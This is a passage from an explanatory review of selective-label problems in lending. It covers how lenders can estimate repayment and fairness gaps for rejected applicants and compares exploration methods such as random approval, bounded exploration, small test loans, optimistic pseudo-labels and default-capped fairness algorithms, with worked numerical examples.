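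This works even though the existing score is biased, because a rough guess about rejected applicants is better than leaving them out of the test. In the simulations, it only partly corrected the error in the default rate, reducing it from 20 percentage points to 9. The researchers estimated that better testing could raise profit by up to 5.7 cents per dollar lent by helping a lender choose how many people to approve, and that better training could raise it by up to 2.1 cents. Both figures assume loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest.

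A lender could not have produced this table without a random sample. Monedo had to lend to people it would normally reject before anyone could tell which method worked on its applicants.

### Measuring fairness with predicted outcomes

Fairness measures are harder to repair than accuracy measures, because errors about rejected applicants can differ between groups. As explained earlier, a lender's own loan book always gives an equal-opportunity gap of zero. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that it can also mislead about *qualification parity*, which compares the share of each group who would repay. Measured on approved applicants, that share becomes

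P(repay | approved) = P(repay) × TPR / approval rate.

In the earlier ten-applicant example, four out of five people in each group would repay, so the true qualification gap is zero. But borrowers repaid three of the four loans in group A and both loans in group B, so the gap in the loan book is 25 percentage points. The loan book therefore wrongly suggests that the groups differ in qualification, and it doesn't reveal the equal-opportunity gap between them.

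A lender can try to do better by predicting the missing outcomes. Let *Y* be 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 otherwise, let *A* be 1 for an approved applicant, and let *Ŷ* be the predicted outcome. The lender uses the real outcome where it has one and the prediction elsewhere, so the completed outcome is

*Ỹ* = *AY* + (1 − *A*)*Ŷ* = *Y* + (1 − *A*)(*Ŷ* − *Y*).

The last term is zero for everyone the lender approved. For group *i*, let *rᵢ* be the share it rejected and *eᵢ* the average of *Ŷ* − *Y* among them. Averaging over the group gives

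E[*Ỹ*] = E[*Y*] + *rᵢeᵢ*,

and subtracting group 0 from group 1 gives

measured gap = true gap + (*r*₁*e*₁ − *r*₀*e*₀).

Suppose the lender rejects 60% of group 1 and underestimates their repayment rate by 10 percentage points, so *r*₁ = 0.6 and *e*₁ = −0.10. It rejects 30% of group 0 and underestimates theirs by 5 points, so *r*₀ = 0.3 and *e*₀ = −0.05. The measured gap is then off by

0.6 × (−0.10) − 0.3 × (−0.05) = −0.060 + 0.015 = −0.045,

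or −4.5 percentage points. If the groups are equally qualified, group 1 will look 4.5 points worse. If group 1 is really 4.5 points better, the groups will look equal. Equally accurate predictions for both groups would not remove the problem. With an error of −10 points in each, the measured gap would still be off by 3 points, because the lender relies on predictions for more of group 1.

For equal opportunity, the error multiplies each group's true positive rate by 1 − *rᵢeᵢ*/P(*Ỹ* = 1). Group B in the ten-applicant example has a true positive rate of 50%, and the lender rejects 60% of the group. If the lender underestimates the rejected members' repayment rate by 10 points, it will estimate that 74% of the group would repay, when the true figure is 80%, and will measure a true positive rate of 40/74, or 54%. Underestimating how many rejected applicants would repay makes a lender look fairer,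 because it counts fewer of its rejections as mistakes.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true qualification gap is within a tolerance *ω* if the measured gap and the prediction term are each no larger than *ω*/2. With a tolerance of 5 points, the limit for each is 2.5, so the 4.5-point error above is too large. *eᵢ* can't be observed directly, so they estimate it from past loans with inverse-probability weights and add a margin for uncertainty. The margin grows when rejected applicants differ more from accepted ones and shrinks as loans accumulate. The estimate also needs a weaker form of positivity, in which each applicant must have had a chance of approval under some earlier policy, but not necessarily under the current one.

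Their algorithm, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. It penalises measured gaps above *ω*/2 and policies that separate accepted and rejected applicants too sharply. It therefore approves some applicants at random rather than relying on inference alone. The researchers tested it in a simulated credit market where each person has a score from 1 to 10 that rises after a repayment and falls after a default. They compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm that only maximises reward, and with POCAR, which has a fairness penalty. One version of POCAR measured the gap on approved applicants, and another used the true gap, which requires every applicant's label.

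| Agent | True equal-opportunity gap | Accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, gap measured on approved applicants | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR, true gap visible | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, some applicants rejected outright | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The ordinary version of POCAR behaved like PPO because its measured gap was always zero, so its penalty never applied. SELLF did about as well on fairness as the version given the true gap (the paper's text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05, not 0.03), and it earned more because it accepted more people. Both earned much less than PPO, which gained about 625 on a starting balance of 1,000, compared with about 246 for SELLF. The version of SELLF that rejected anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval violated the positivity assumption and still did well, though prediction is much easier with ten possible scores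 than it is for a real lender. In a simulated school admissions task with 126 features, SELLF and the agent given the true gap both ended with a qualification gap of 0.12, well above the target of 0.05.

### Giving a range instead of a single answer

A lender that doesn't trust either assumption can work out which answers its data rule out. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from the default rate *μ*₁(*x*) among approved applicants with features *x*. Let *r*(*x*) be the share of such applicants who did not get a loan, and *δ*(*x*) the amount by which their default rate would exceed that of the approved ones. The default rate for everyone with those features is

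*μ*(*x*) = *μ*₁(*x*) + *r*(*x*)*δ*(*x*).

Selection on observables sets *δ*(*x*) to zero. The opposite extreme is to assume nothing and let the missing default rate be anything from 0% to 100%. That approach produced the range of 11% to 98% for repayment among LendingClub's applicants. Rambachan and colleagues let the lender choose limits on *δ*(*x*) between these extremes.

Suppose a lender approved 60% of applicants, and 10% of those borrowers defaulted. With no assumptions about the rejected applicants, the default rate if everyone had received a loan could be anywhere from 6% to 46%. If the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones but no more than twice as risky, the range narrows to between 10% and 14%. With the payoffs given earlier, a loan is worth making if the chance of default is below 28.6%. The narrower range is entirely below that threshold,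 so under the lender's assumption, lending to the whole group would be profitable. Without the assumption, the lender can't tell, because the wider range extends above the threshold.

Other data can supply the limits. Many rejected applicants have credit elsewhere, so the lender may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that card and loan outcomes match as often among rejected applicants as among approved ones with the same features. If the outcomes match 80% of the time and 15% of the rejected applicants defaulted on a card, between 5% and 35% of them would have defaulted on the loan. This method doesn't work for applicants with no other credit, who are often the people the lender knows least about.

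The researchers applied the method to personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Changing the limit on *δ* substantially changed which applicants their models rated as low risk. An analysis that ignored unrecorded factors suggested that an existing credit score was more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. The researchers then calculated how strong the unrecorded factors would have to be for that difference to disappear, so that readers can judge whether such strong factors are plausible. All these calculations require that every type of applicant had some chance of approval. If a lender approved nobody of a given type, *μ*₁(*x*) does not exist for that type, and the range is 0% to 100% without an outside assumption.

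Coston and colleagues calculate a different kind of range. Many credit models can be almost equally accurate overall but treat groups differently, so the researchers search for the smallest and largest gaps between groups among all models whose error is within a set tolerance, such as 1% of an existing model's. This range reflects the lender's freedom to choose a model. It doesn't include uncertainty about the missing outcomes, which the researchers fill in by extrapolation. In their Australian data, they measured the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and all other applicants. Testing only on funded applicants made this gap look too small for every method. A lender can avoid that mistake by scoring all its applications, because calculating predicted risk doesn't require repayment outcomes.

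### Paying for more information about an applicant

A lender can find out more about applicants before deciding, instead of guessing how those it rejected would have repaid. For someone without a credit history, it could check whether they pay electricity and phone bills on time. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, work out whom a lender with a fixed budget should screen this way.

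In one example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and lending to each is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no history, and lending to one of them is worth $500 on average. Loans to about half of the eight are worth $1,000 each and loans to the rest are worth nothing, and a check reveals which kind an applicant is. Without checks, the lender makes five loans to the people with histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it checks all eight people without histories, it spends $400 and has enough left for four loans worth $1,000 each, for a total of $4,000. All the loans then go to the group that looked worse at first.

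Checks are most useful for applicants near the cutoff, where the result could change the decision. At the payoffs used earlier, a lender rejects applicants with a 70% chance of repaying. If a check could split them into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance, the lender would approve the first group and earn an average of 130 on each loan. Since half the applicants would be approved, the check would be worth up to 65 per applicant.

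Cai and colleagues also tested their method on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people. The lender had a total budget of $150,000 and could pay $100 to check any of the 28% of people who did not own their home. They required $50,000 of the social value to go to this group. The best policy with checks then produced $119,000 of value, 17% more than the $102,000 from the best policy without them.

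The method assumes that the lender already knows how well its screening results predict repayment. In the German Credit test, the researchers used a model trained on the outcomes of all 1,000 people. A real lender could screen a small random sample of applicants to learn how many pay their bills on time. But it would still have to lend to some of the people it has always rejected to learn how well paying bills on time predicts repayment among them.

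## How can a lender explore, and what does each method cost?

The most direct way for a lender to get these missing outcomes is to approve some rejected applicants at random, as Monedo did. A lender can also choose these applicants more carefully, lend them less money, or explore less as it learns.

| Method | Who can get an exploratory loan | How often | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval | Anyone the model rejects | A small fixed share | Many loans to very risky people |
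| Stochastic policy | Anyone the model rejects | More often close to approval | Noisy estimates for people far from approval |
| Bounded exploration | Rejected applicants above a minimum score | A share that falls over time | Slower learning |
| Small loans | Rejected applicants above a minimum score | A share that falls over time | Some bad risks repay small loans |
| Optimism | Rejected applicants whom one more good outcome would tip into approval | Less often as data accumulate | Can give up on a good group after a few defaults |
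| Uncertainty-based | Applicants whose predictions are too imprecise to settle the decision | A set share of applicants | Needs reliable estimates of uncertainty |

### Random approval

A lender can keep its usual model but give each rejected applicant a small probability *ε* of approval, such as 1%. Every type of applicant then has some chance of a loan, so the lender eventually sees outcomes for every type. But most of the money lent this way goes to people who are very unlikely to repay.

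The earlier example with two score distributions, in which people who would repay average 700 and people who would default average 600, shows the cost. At the payoffs of 200 and 500, the best cutoff is no longer 650 but 673, the score at which 5/7 of applicants would repay. Below it, the expected loss grows quickly and then levels off:

| Score | Chance of repaying | Expected payoff of a loan |
|---|---|---|
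| 660 | 60% | −81 |
| 640 | 40% | −219 |
| 600 | 12% | −417 |
| 550 | 2% | −487 |

Of all applicants scoring below 673, 24% would repay, so a random exploratory loan loses 331 on average. About 60% of these loans go to people with less than a 25% chance of repaying. If a lender makes such loans to 1% of 10,000 rejected applicants, it loses about 33,000.

These figures assume that the lender already has the right cutoff. If its cutoff is too high, some exploratory loans make money. In the wrongly closed score band, where 85% of applicants would repay, each loan earns 95 on average. But the lender learns slowly there, because approving 1% of 500 applicants a year produces only five outcomes.

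### Why a learned cutoff can stay wrong

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows why fitting a better model to the loans a lender already has can fail to prevent these losses.

Suppose a lender has only ever lent to people with scores above 660, and it looks for the cutoff that would have earned the most on its past loans. Cutoffs of 600, 640 and 660 would all have approved every past borrower, so they earn the same on these data. If the best cutoff is really 640, the lender has no evidence of that. Proposition 1 in the paper shows more generally that if a lender has been rejecting a profitable type of applicant, at least one of the rules that look best on its data still rejects them. A model that extrapolates well may find the right rule, but the lender can't identify it from the data alone.

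Proposition 2 covers repeated retraining by a lender whose first rule is too strict. Let *δₜ* be an upper limit on the chance that update *t* approves anyone whom the previous rule rejected. The chance that the lender has reached the best rule after *T* updates is then at most the sum of the *δₜ*. Some learning algorithms, such as gradient-boosted trees, change their rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If such an algorithm's rule makes no errors on approved applicants, *δₜ* is zero and the lender never recovers. This must be rare in lending, because some approved borrowers default unexpectedly. The propositions explain how a lender gets stuck, but not how often.

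The researchers also simulated a new bank that needs 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank starts with a fixed credit-score cutoff, collects repayment data, fits a logistic regression, and then approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. They tried starting cutoffs from 500 to 800, drawing 10,000 scores each time from a population that was 80% white and 20% Black. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending rules because the fitted model was wrong about scores outside its training data. More data of the same kind would not have helped, but lower starting cutoffs could lead to nearly optimal rules. The useless rules approved the two groups at equal rates, so a lender that checked only for equal approval rates would not have noticed the problem.

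### Replacing the cutoff with probabilities

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend an *exploring policy*, which gives every type of applicant a probability of approval above zero. The lender could randomize its decisions or approve every *n*-th applicant regardless of score. With data from such a policy, the lender can use inverse-probability weights to estimate what any other policy would earn, including policies that approve people it usually rejects.

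They test two kinds of exploring policy. Both compute a number *s* for each applicant from the recorded features. A *logistic policy* approves the applicant with probability

σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

so even a very good applicant is sometimes rejected. A *semi-logistic policy* approves everyone with *s* of zero or more and uses the probability σ(*s*) only below zero. An applicant with *s* = −1 then has a 27% chance of a loan, one with *s* = −3 has a 5% chance, and one with *s* = −5 has a 0.7% chance. The semi-logistic policy suits lending better, because turning away people whom the model expects to repay costs money and is hard to justify to them.

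The lender makes fewer loans to the riskiest applicants under this policy than under random approval at a fixed rate. But a loan to someone with a 0.7% chance of approval gets a weight of about 149 in the next update, so one lucky repayment can change the whole policy. The lender could reduce this noise by combining data from several past policies.

The main experiment used real criminal records from Broward County, Florida, rather than loan data. The news organisation ProPublica compiled these records into the COMPAS dataset. The algorithm decided whether to release each person, and it received rearrest data only for the people it released. Each method started from a model trained on 500 random cases, then made 4,096 decisions in each of 200 steps, drawing people repeatedly from the same dataset. The researchers reported medians over 30 runs.

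The fixed-cutoff method did slightly better at the start, but the exploring policies then overtook it. After step 100, they were ahead on total payoff, including their losses from exploration. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, even with no fairness constraint. In a simulation with artificial data, the fixed cutoff got stuck even though the chance of a good outcome rose steadily with the score.

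Exploration therefore made up for its losses in this test, but slowly. A hundred steps are about 410,000 decisions, slightly more than all the applications LendingClub received in 2012. A small lender could take many years to make that many. The researchers point out that the COMPAS records probably also have selective labels, so even the "true" outcomes in the test may not represent everyone.

### Exploring only near the cutoff

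Since the riskiest exploratory loans lose the most, a lender could refuse to explore below some minimum score. But this truncates the data again, and truncation distorted the original estimates. The bounded exploration method of Yang and colleagues sets the minimum so that the lender can still detect its own errors.

In each round the lender uses a cutoff *θ*, a lower bound *LB*, and an exploration probability *ε*. It approves everyone above *θ*, rejects everyone below *LB*, and approves people between the two with probability *ε*. The cutoff is the best one according to the lender's current estimates, subject to any fairness constraint. Yang and colleagues define the best cutoff as the one with the fewest wrong decisions, but the example here still judges cutoffs by money.

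To set the lower bound, the lender picks a reference point *ω* in the score distribution of people who would default, such as its median. Let *F*(*x*) be the estimated share of these people with scores up to *x*. The lower bound satisfies

*F*(*ω*) − *F*(*LB*) = *F*(*θ*) − *F*(*ω*).

The lender expects as many defaulters between *LB* and *ω* as between *ω* and *θ*, so *ω* is the median of the defaulters in the exploration range. In the example, the defaulters' median is 600 and the cutoff is 673. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the lower bound is as far below 600 as the cutoff is above it, which puts it at 527.

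This rule lets the lender check its estimate. Suppose defaulters' scores average 600, but the lender thinks they average 620. Its cutoff is then 689 and its lower bound is 551, and it expects half the defaulters in that range to score below 620. When it lends there, 62% do. The median score of the defaulters it observes is 608, so it changes its estimate to 608 and recalculates the cutoff and lower bound. With a large enough batch of loans, the next estimate is 603. Once the estimate is right, equal numbers of defaulters fall on each side of it, and the estimate stops changing.

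The lender similarly updates its estimate for people who would repay. As with random exploration, both updates use only a share *ε* of the outcomes above the cutoff, which keeps the sample representative.

Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if both distributions have a single peak, *ε* stays above zero, and the cutoff always lies between the two reference points. As in their result on truncation, the lender must already know the shape of each distribution and have only one number left to estimate for each. The method also needs a single score per applicant. On the Adult dataset, compressing several features into one score reduced performance by about 5%.

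The exploration probability, *ε*, can be so large that few lenders would accept it. The algorithm starts at *ε* = 1, so at first it approves everyone above the lower bound. It can then reduce *ε* on a fixed schedule or according to how far observed errors differ from predicted ones. In the Adult experiment, *ε* fell by 0.1 after every 10,000 people. Starting from 1, it would still have been 0.6 at the end of the data.

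### What a lower bound saves

A lender can explore less deeply by choosing a higher reference point, such as the 60th percentile of the defaulters' scores instead of the median. The table shows the example's cost per 1,000 rejected applicants, assuming *ε* is 10% and the estimates are correct.

| Rule | Lowest score explored | Exploratory loans | Average loss per loan | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
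| Random approval | none | 100 | 331 | 33,100 |
| Lower bound from the median | 527 | 94 | 321 | 30,200 |
| Lower bound from the 60th percentile | 570 | 77 | 285 | 22,100 |

The median rule saves only 9%, because few applicants have scores below 527. The 60th percentile rule saves a third. But the lender learns more slowly, since it sees fewer low scores, and it makes more wrong decisions while its estimates are still inaccurate.

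Whether the saving is worth the delay depends on how one counts mistakes. Yang and colleagues compared the methods in simulations using two measures. *Regret* here is the number of wrong approvals and rejections a lender makes beyond those made by a lender that knows the true distributions. *Weighted regret* gives each mistake a weight that grows exponentially with the applicant's distance from the cutoff.

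| Method | Rank on regret (1 is best) | Rank on weighted regret |
|---|---|---|
| Random approval below the cutoff | 1 | 3 |
| Lower bound from the median | 2 | 2 |
| Lower bound from the 60th percentile | 3 | 1 |

Neither measure matches a real lender's losses. Plain regret counts a loan to someone just below the cutoff the same as a loan to someone with almost no chance of repaying, although the losses in the example are 81 and 487. Exponential weights exaggerate the losses at very low scores. A lender can lose no more than the loan itself, so for a loan of fixed size the expected loss levels off near 500, however low the score. A lender would have to repeat the comparison with its own payoffs to know which method is cheaper. Under plain regret, lending without exploration did badly, because its total errors grew faster than the number of applicants.

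In another simulation, a lender that explored more deeply approved more people who defaulted, but it corrected its estimates sooner and in the end rejected fewer good applicants.

### Small loans as tests

A lender can also reduce its losses by making exploratory loans smaller. Someone who asks for $5,000 might get $500 first, or a credit card with a low limit. But a person who can repay $500 may still default on $5,000.

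Yang and colleagues describe this with a probability *γ* that a borrower who would default on the full loan repays the small one. Anyone who defaults on the small loan would also default on the full one. Suppose a lender tests 100 rejected applicants, of whom 30 would repay a full loan. If a full loan earns 200 when repaid and loses 500 on default, lending to all 100 produces a net loss of 29,000. If the small loans are a tenth of the size and *γ* is 0.5, the 30 good borrowers earn the lender 20 each, and half of the 70 bad ones default and lose it 50 each, for a net loss of 1,150. (The model counts no gain from bad borrowers who repay.) The test with small loans costs about 25 times less, but 65 people repay, of whom only 30 would repay a full loan.

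If the lender knew *γ*, it could correct for this. With 35 defaults and a *γ* of 0.5, it would infer 70 bad risks. But to learn *γ*, it would have to make full loans to some people who passed the small test.

In the researchers' proof, the lender treats small-loan repayments as unreliable and leaves them out when it updates its estimates, so it has fewer outcomes to learn from and learns more slowly. Their Theorem 4 covers two periods, with exploration only in the first, and assumes normal distributions with equal variance. Under these conditions, the second-period cutoff is on average at least as far from the best one after small loans as after full loans.

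Small loans can still cost less overall. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the numbers of applicants in the two periods, *α*₁ and *α*₀ the shares who would repay and default, *G* the gain on a full loan, *L* the loss when a full loan defaults, and *ℓ* the loss when a small one does. Theorem 5 says that small loans have the lower total cost if

(1 − *N*₂/*N*₁)(*Lα*₀ − *Gα*₁) ≥ *ℓ*(1 − *γ*)*α*₀.

With *L* = 500, *G* = 200, *ℓ* = 50, *γ* = 0.5 and equal shares of good and bad applicants, the condition becomes 150(1 − *N*₂/*N*₁) ≥ 12.5, which holds only if the second period has at most 92% as many applicants as the first. A lender normally explores because it expects many more applicants later, and with these numbers the theorem does not cover that case.

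The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so small loans can cost less even when it fails. In the researchers' simulations with the Adult data and with credit scores, 500 people arrived in each period, which makes the left side of the condition zero, so the condition can't hold. Small loans still had the lower total cost. The lender also corrected its estimates more slowly with small loans, as Theorem 4 predicts.

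By the paper's own definition, a higher *γ* means that more bad borrowers pass the small-loan test, which makes the test cheaper but less informative. The paper is therefore wrong to describe a high *γ* as a sign that the small loan identifies bad risks accurately.

### Giving applicants the benefit of the doubt

The methods so far leave the choice of recipients partly to chance. A lender can instead approve applicants when its evidence against them is weak. Pacchiano and colleagues do this with an algorithm named PLOT, short for "pseudo-labels for optimism". For each batch of applicants, the lender:

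1. trains its model on the outcomes of past loans;
2. takes a random share of the applicants whom this model rejects and adds them to the data as if they had repaid;
3. trains a copy of the model on the enlarged data;
4. approves the applicants whom the copy accepts, and later records their real outcomes in place of the invented ones.

The same idea works in the score band that closed after seven repayments out of ten. The lender counts the next applicant in advance as having repaid, which gives 8 out of 11, or 72.7%. This is above the break-even rate of 71.4%, so the lender makes the loan. If the borrower repays, the band's real record is high enough to keep it open. If the borrower defaults, the record is 7 out of 11. Adding another invented repayment gives 8 out of 12, or 66.7%, so the band stays closed.

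Optimism has less effect as data accumulate. With 71 repayments out of 100, one invented repayment raises the rate to 71.3%, which is still too low to lend. The lender therefore takes chances mainly on people it knows little about, and real defaults soon outweigh the invented repayments. But in the small band, a single further default can shut out good borrowers again. The lender could give the invented repayment more weight, but it would then make more bad loans.

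Pacchiano and colleagues prove that PLOT's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of applicants under two demanding conditions. Every applicant's chance of repaying must be at least a fixed distance from the break-even point, and the weight on invented repayments must increase over time. In their experiments they kept the weight at 1, so they tested a less optimistic version than the one in the proof.

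They compared PLOT with a greedy learner, random exploration that faded over time, and NeuralUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to a neural network's predictions. The tasks were to predict high incomes in the Adult data, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and whether a handwritten digit was a 5. Over 2,000 batches of 32 cases, PLOT's regret was about as low as the best alternatives' on the first two tasks, and lower on the digits. Its results also varied less between runs than NeuralUCB's or the greedy learner's. None of the tasks involved loan repayment.

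Their most useful result for a lender is that, among cases the ordinary model rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. Suppose 20% of rejected applicants would repay, and random exploratory loans would lose an average of 360 each. If good applicants were three times as likely to be chosen as bad ones, 43% of exploratory borrowers would repay and the average loss would be 200. If they were five times as likely, the average loss would be 111.

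### When should a lender stop exploring?

An exploratory loan is worth more when the lender knows little and has many future applicants. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out the best policy for a lender that weighs the cost of learning against future profit. In the simplest case, the lender ignores applicants' features and decides only whether to keep lending to one group. The best policy is to lend as long as the estimated repayment rate is above a threshold, which rises as the lender observes more outcomes.

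Suppose 70% of past borrowers in a group have repaid, so that each further loan has an estimated payoff of −10. If the estimate is based on ten loans, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 80% or more, which would make each future loan worth at least 60, so it makes sense to keep lending for a while. After 1,000 loans, the standard error is 1.4 points. Even if the true rate is one standard error higher, lending only breaks even, so there is almost nothing to gain by continuing.

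If there are a limited number of applicant types, the lender can run a separate policy of this kind for each. When there are too many types, Wei uses a classifier to estimate repayment rates and refits it on resampled data to measure its uncertainty. In experiments, the separate policies consistently earned more than the alternatives and needed no tuning.

A lender's best policy can still shut out good borrowers. In an earlier paper, Wei studies a lender that values future profit less than present profit and must decide when to stop lending to a group. Stopping is permanent, so a few unlucky early defaults can end lending to a profitable group. The lender accepts that risk because continuing to test every group with early defaults would cost more than it expects to gain. A lender that cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should instead always keep some chance of approval,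 whatever it has seen so far. People in a wrongly closed group would benefit from longer exploration than a lender that discounts the future would choose.

### Uncertainty and gaps between groups

Predictions are less certain for groups with little lending history, so a lender that explores where it is uncertain will give these groups more of its exploratory loans. This can narrow gaps between groups without any rule that mentions group membership. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in simulations.

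Their lender fits a logistic regression and updates it every quarter. It approves clear good risks, rejects clear bad ones, and can set aside a share of applicants for exploration. The researchers compared an ordinary lender that doesn't explore with four alternatives:

- *Naive exploration* picks people at random from the uncertain region between clear approval and clear rejection.
- *Probability-weighted exploration* picks people from the same region but favours those with a higher predicted chance of repaying.
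- *Uncertainty-aware exploration* picks at random among people whose 95% confidence interval includes the approval threshold.
- *Counterfactual utility* makes no exploratory loans. It trains the model on the payoffs of approved loans plus the predicted payoffs of rejected ones.

Suppose the threshold is 71.4% and two applicants each have a predicted repayment rate of 65%. One has a long credit history and a margin of error of 2 points, and the other has a short history and a margin of 10 points. Only the second could get a loan under uncertainty-aware exploration, because the top of their interval is 75%, which is above the threshold, while the top of the first applicant's is 67%. The paper argues that exploration should be proportional to uncertainty, but this rule gives everyone whose interval includes the threshold the same chance of a loan, however wide the interval is.

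Counterfactual utility works more like optimism. The researchers' training formula gives the model a better score when it predicts higher repayment rates for rejected applicants. Only the approved loans in the same equation constrain those predictions.

The simulated data could contain several kinds of bias. Under *historical bias*, one group really does have lower incomes or repay less because of past disadvantage. Under *measurement bias*, the records are wrong, for instance by understating one group's income or repayment. The researchers imposed no fairness constraint and measured gaps between groups using the true outcomes.

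In the paper's main results, counterfactual utility reduced the gaps the most when the repayment data contained moderate historical and measurement bias, and it did so at little or no cost in profit. The other methods had very similar results. In a wider set of simulations in the appendix, however, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable method, and it had the largest gaps when the lender relied on a distorted measure of income. Probability-weighted exploration earned the most in nearly every condition there, more than not exploring. Counterfactual utility therefore reduced the gaps with little loss of profit in only some of the conditions tested.

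Lenders that used probability-weighted or uncertainty-aware exploration had smaller and less variable gaps in approval rates than the ordinary lender in all conditions. This supports the idea that exploration alone can help groups with little lending history. The simulations may understate its value because the lender saw the outcomes of all applicants in the first quarter, so no group started with the very thin records that cause lock-outs.

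Exploration can't fix inaccurate records, because if a lender's files understate how often one group repays, the recorded outcomes of its exploratory loans will contain the same error. Gaps between groups in the share of good applicants rejected were the hardest to control. Every method, including those that explored, produced large gaps under some types of bias.

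## How do fairness constraints on exploration and on exploitation work?

In every round, a lender that explores uses its model to decide on applicants it knows enough about, and picks some of the others for exploratory loans. Keswani and colleagues let the lender apply a fairness rule to either decision or both. *Exploit fairness* constrains the model, and *explore fairness* changes who gets the exploratory loans.

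In every round, their algorithm also caps the false discovery rate, which is the share of approved applicants who default. The exploration methods in the previous section have no such cap. For example, Bechavod and colleagues approve everyone in the early rounds to gather data. Keswani and colleagues argue that a bank would be unlikely to accept huge losses in some years in return for information. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (2025) makes a similar point about lending at random, which may raise defaults.

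### One round of the algorithm

Each round brings a new batch of *n* applicants. An applicant's *type* is the combination of their recorded features *x* and their group *z*. The *exploit region* contains the types whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough, and the *explore region* contains all the rest. In each round, the lender:

1. trains a classifier on the exploit region, choosing the one that earns the most while keeping defaults below a cap;
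2. uses it to approve or reject every applicant in the exploit region;
3. works out how many exploratory loans it can afford, picks that many people from the explore region by a weighted lottery, and rejects the others there;
4. observes who repays, and moves types into the exploit region once it has enough information about them.

The example from here on is an invented round with 3,000 applicants. The lender has lent mostly to group A, so it knows more of that group's types.

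| | Group A | Group B | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit region | 1,800 | 200 | 10% |
| Explore region | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| All applicants | 2,400 | 600 | 20% |

In the first step, the lender can't treat its past loans as a representative sample of the exploit region, because it has approved some types more often than others. It therefore reweights them. For each type in the exploit region and each outcome *y*, the training weight is proportional to

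(the type's share of all applicants) × (the share of the type's loans that ended in *y*).

For the three score bands in the earlier table, this gives the same 20% default rate as inverse-probability weights. The lower band had no loans, so it would be in the explore region and training would leave it out.

The weights are right only under selection on observables, which holds for loans the lender made by lottery but may fail for older ones.

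Keswani and colleagues split the loan data in half. They fit a logistic regression classifier to one half, subject to the constraints, and then use the other half to find the approval threshold that earns the most. The constraints apply to the predicted probabilities, and the paper doesn't describe checking whether the final decisions still meet them.

The outcomes of exploratory loans don't enter the training data until their type moves to the exploit region. This slows learning, but it also keeps a few early defaults from removing a type from the lottery, the way they closed the score band in the earlier example. Once the type moves, the classifier determines whether it gets loans, and if the classifier rejects it, the lender may get no more outcomes. Types never move back, so a lender that moved them after ten loans would still face the 18% risk of wrongly rejecting a good band.

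### When does a type leave the explore region?

The algorithm doesn't count loans directly. It adds up the type's lottery weights over past rounds. If *g*(*x*, *z*; *fᵢ*) is the weight in round *i*, when the lender used classifier *fᵢ*, the type moves after round *t* if

*g*(*x*, *z*; *f*₁) + … + *g*(*x*, *z*; *fₜ*) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a fixed threshold. On average, this total rises in proportion to the number of outcomes the lender has seen. It is also practical for a lender with detailed application data, which may never see two identical applicants. The lender can run a new applicant through all its past classifiers and add up the weights they would have given.

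But the total can pass the threshold without any loans. Keswani and colleagues set *τ* to 0.5 in their experiments and made the weights proportional to the predicted chance of a good outcome. If the weights were the predictions themselves, a type with a 60% prediction would leave the explore region after one round, even if the lottery had picked nobody of that type. Elsewhere the paper describes a different test, in which a type leaves the explore region if at least a share *τ* of past classifiers would have approved it. Under that test, a type that every classifier rejects would never leave.

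The printed algorithm, followed literally, also approves nobody in the first round, because the exploit region begins empty and the number of exploratory loans is a fraction of the number of exploit approvals. The surrounding text implies that the lender begins with its old rule, *f*₀. If people made the old decisions, the lender trains a classifier to imitate them.

### How the default cap sets the exploration budget

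Let *α* be the cap on the false discovery rate among all approved applicants, and *α*ₑ a lower cap for the exploit region. If the lender approves *N* people in the exploit region, at most *α*ₑ*N* of them should default. Suppose it also makes *m* exploratory loans and every one of them defaults. The overall cap still holds if

*α*ₑ*N* + *m* ≤ *α*(*N* + *m*).

Collecting the terms in *m* gives the exploration budget:

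*m* ≤ (*α* − *α*ₑ)*N* / (1 − *α*).

With an overall cap of 15%, an exploit cap of 7.5% and 1,000 exploit approvals, the lender can make 0.075 × 1,000 / 0.85 ≈ 88 exploratory loans. In the worst case, all 88 exploratory borrowers and 75 of the exploit borrowers default, which is 163 of 1,088, or about 15%. The printed algorithm also subtracts a small allowance for estimation error. At the payoffs of 200 and 500 used earlier, the exploit approvals earn at least 147,500 and the exploratory loans lose at most 44,000, so the lender makes at least 103,500 in the round.

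This budget is conservative. If half the exploratory borrowers repay, the overall false discovery rate is only 11%. A lender certain that at least half would repay could replace 1 − *α* in the formula with 0.5 − *α* and make 214 exploratory loans under the same cap. But to be certain of that, it would need evidence about people it has rarely or never lent to.

The budget also shrinks as the number of exploit approvals falls. A lender with only 100 exploit approvals could make eight exploratory loans, so exploration is most limited for the lenders that know the least. Lowering the exploit cap allows more exploration. With a cap of 5%, for example, the lender could make about 118 exploratory loans per 1,000 exploit approvals. But the classifier may then have to reject more applicants in the exploit region to meet the lower cap.

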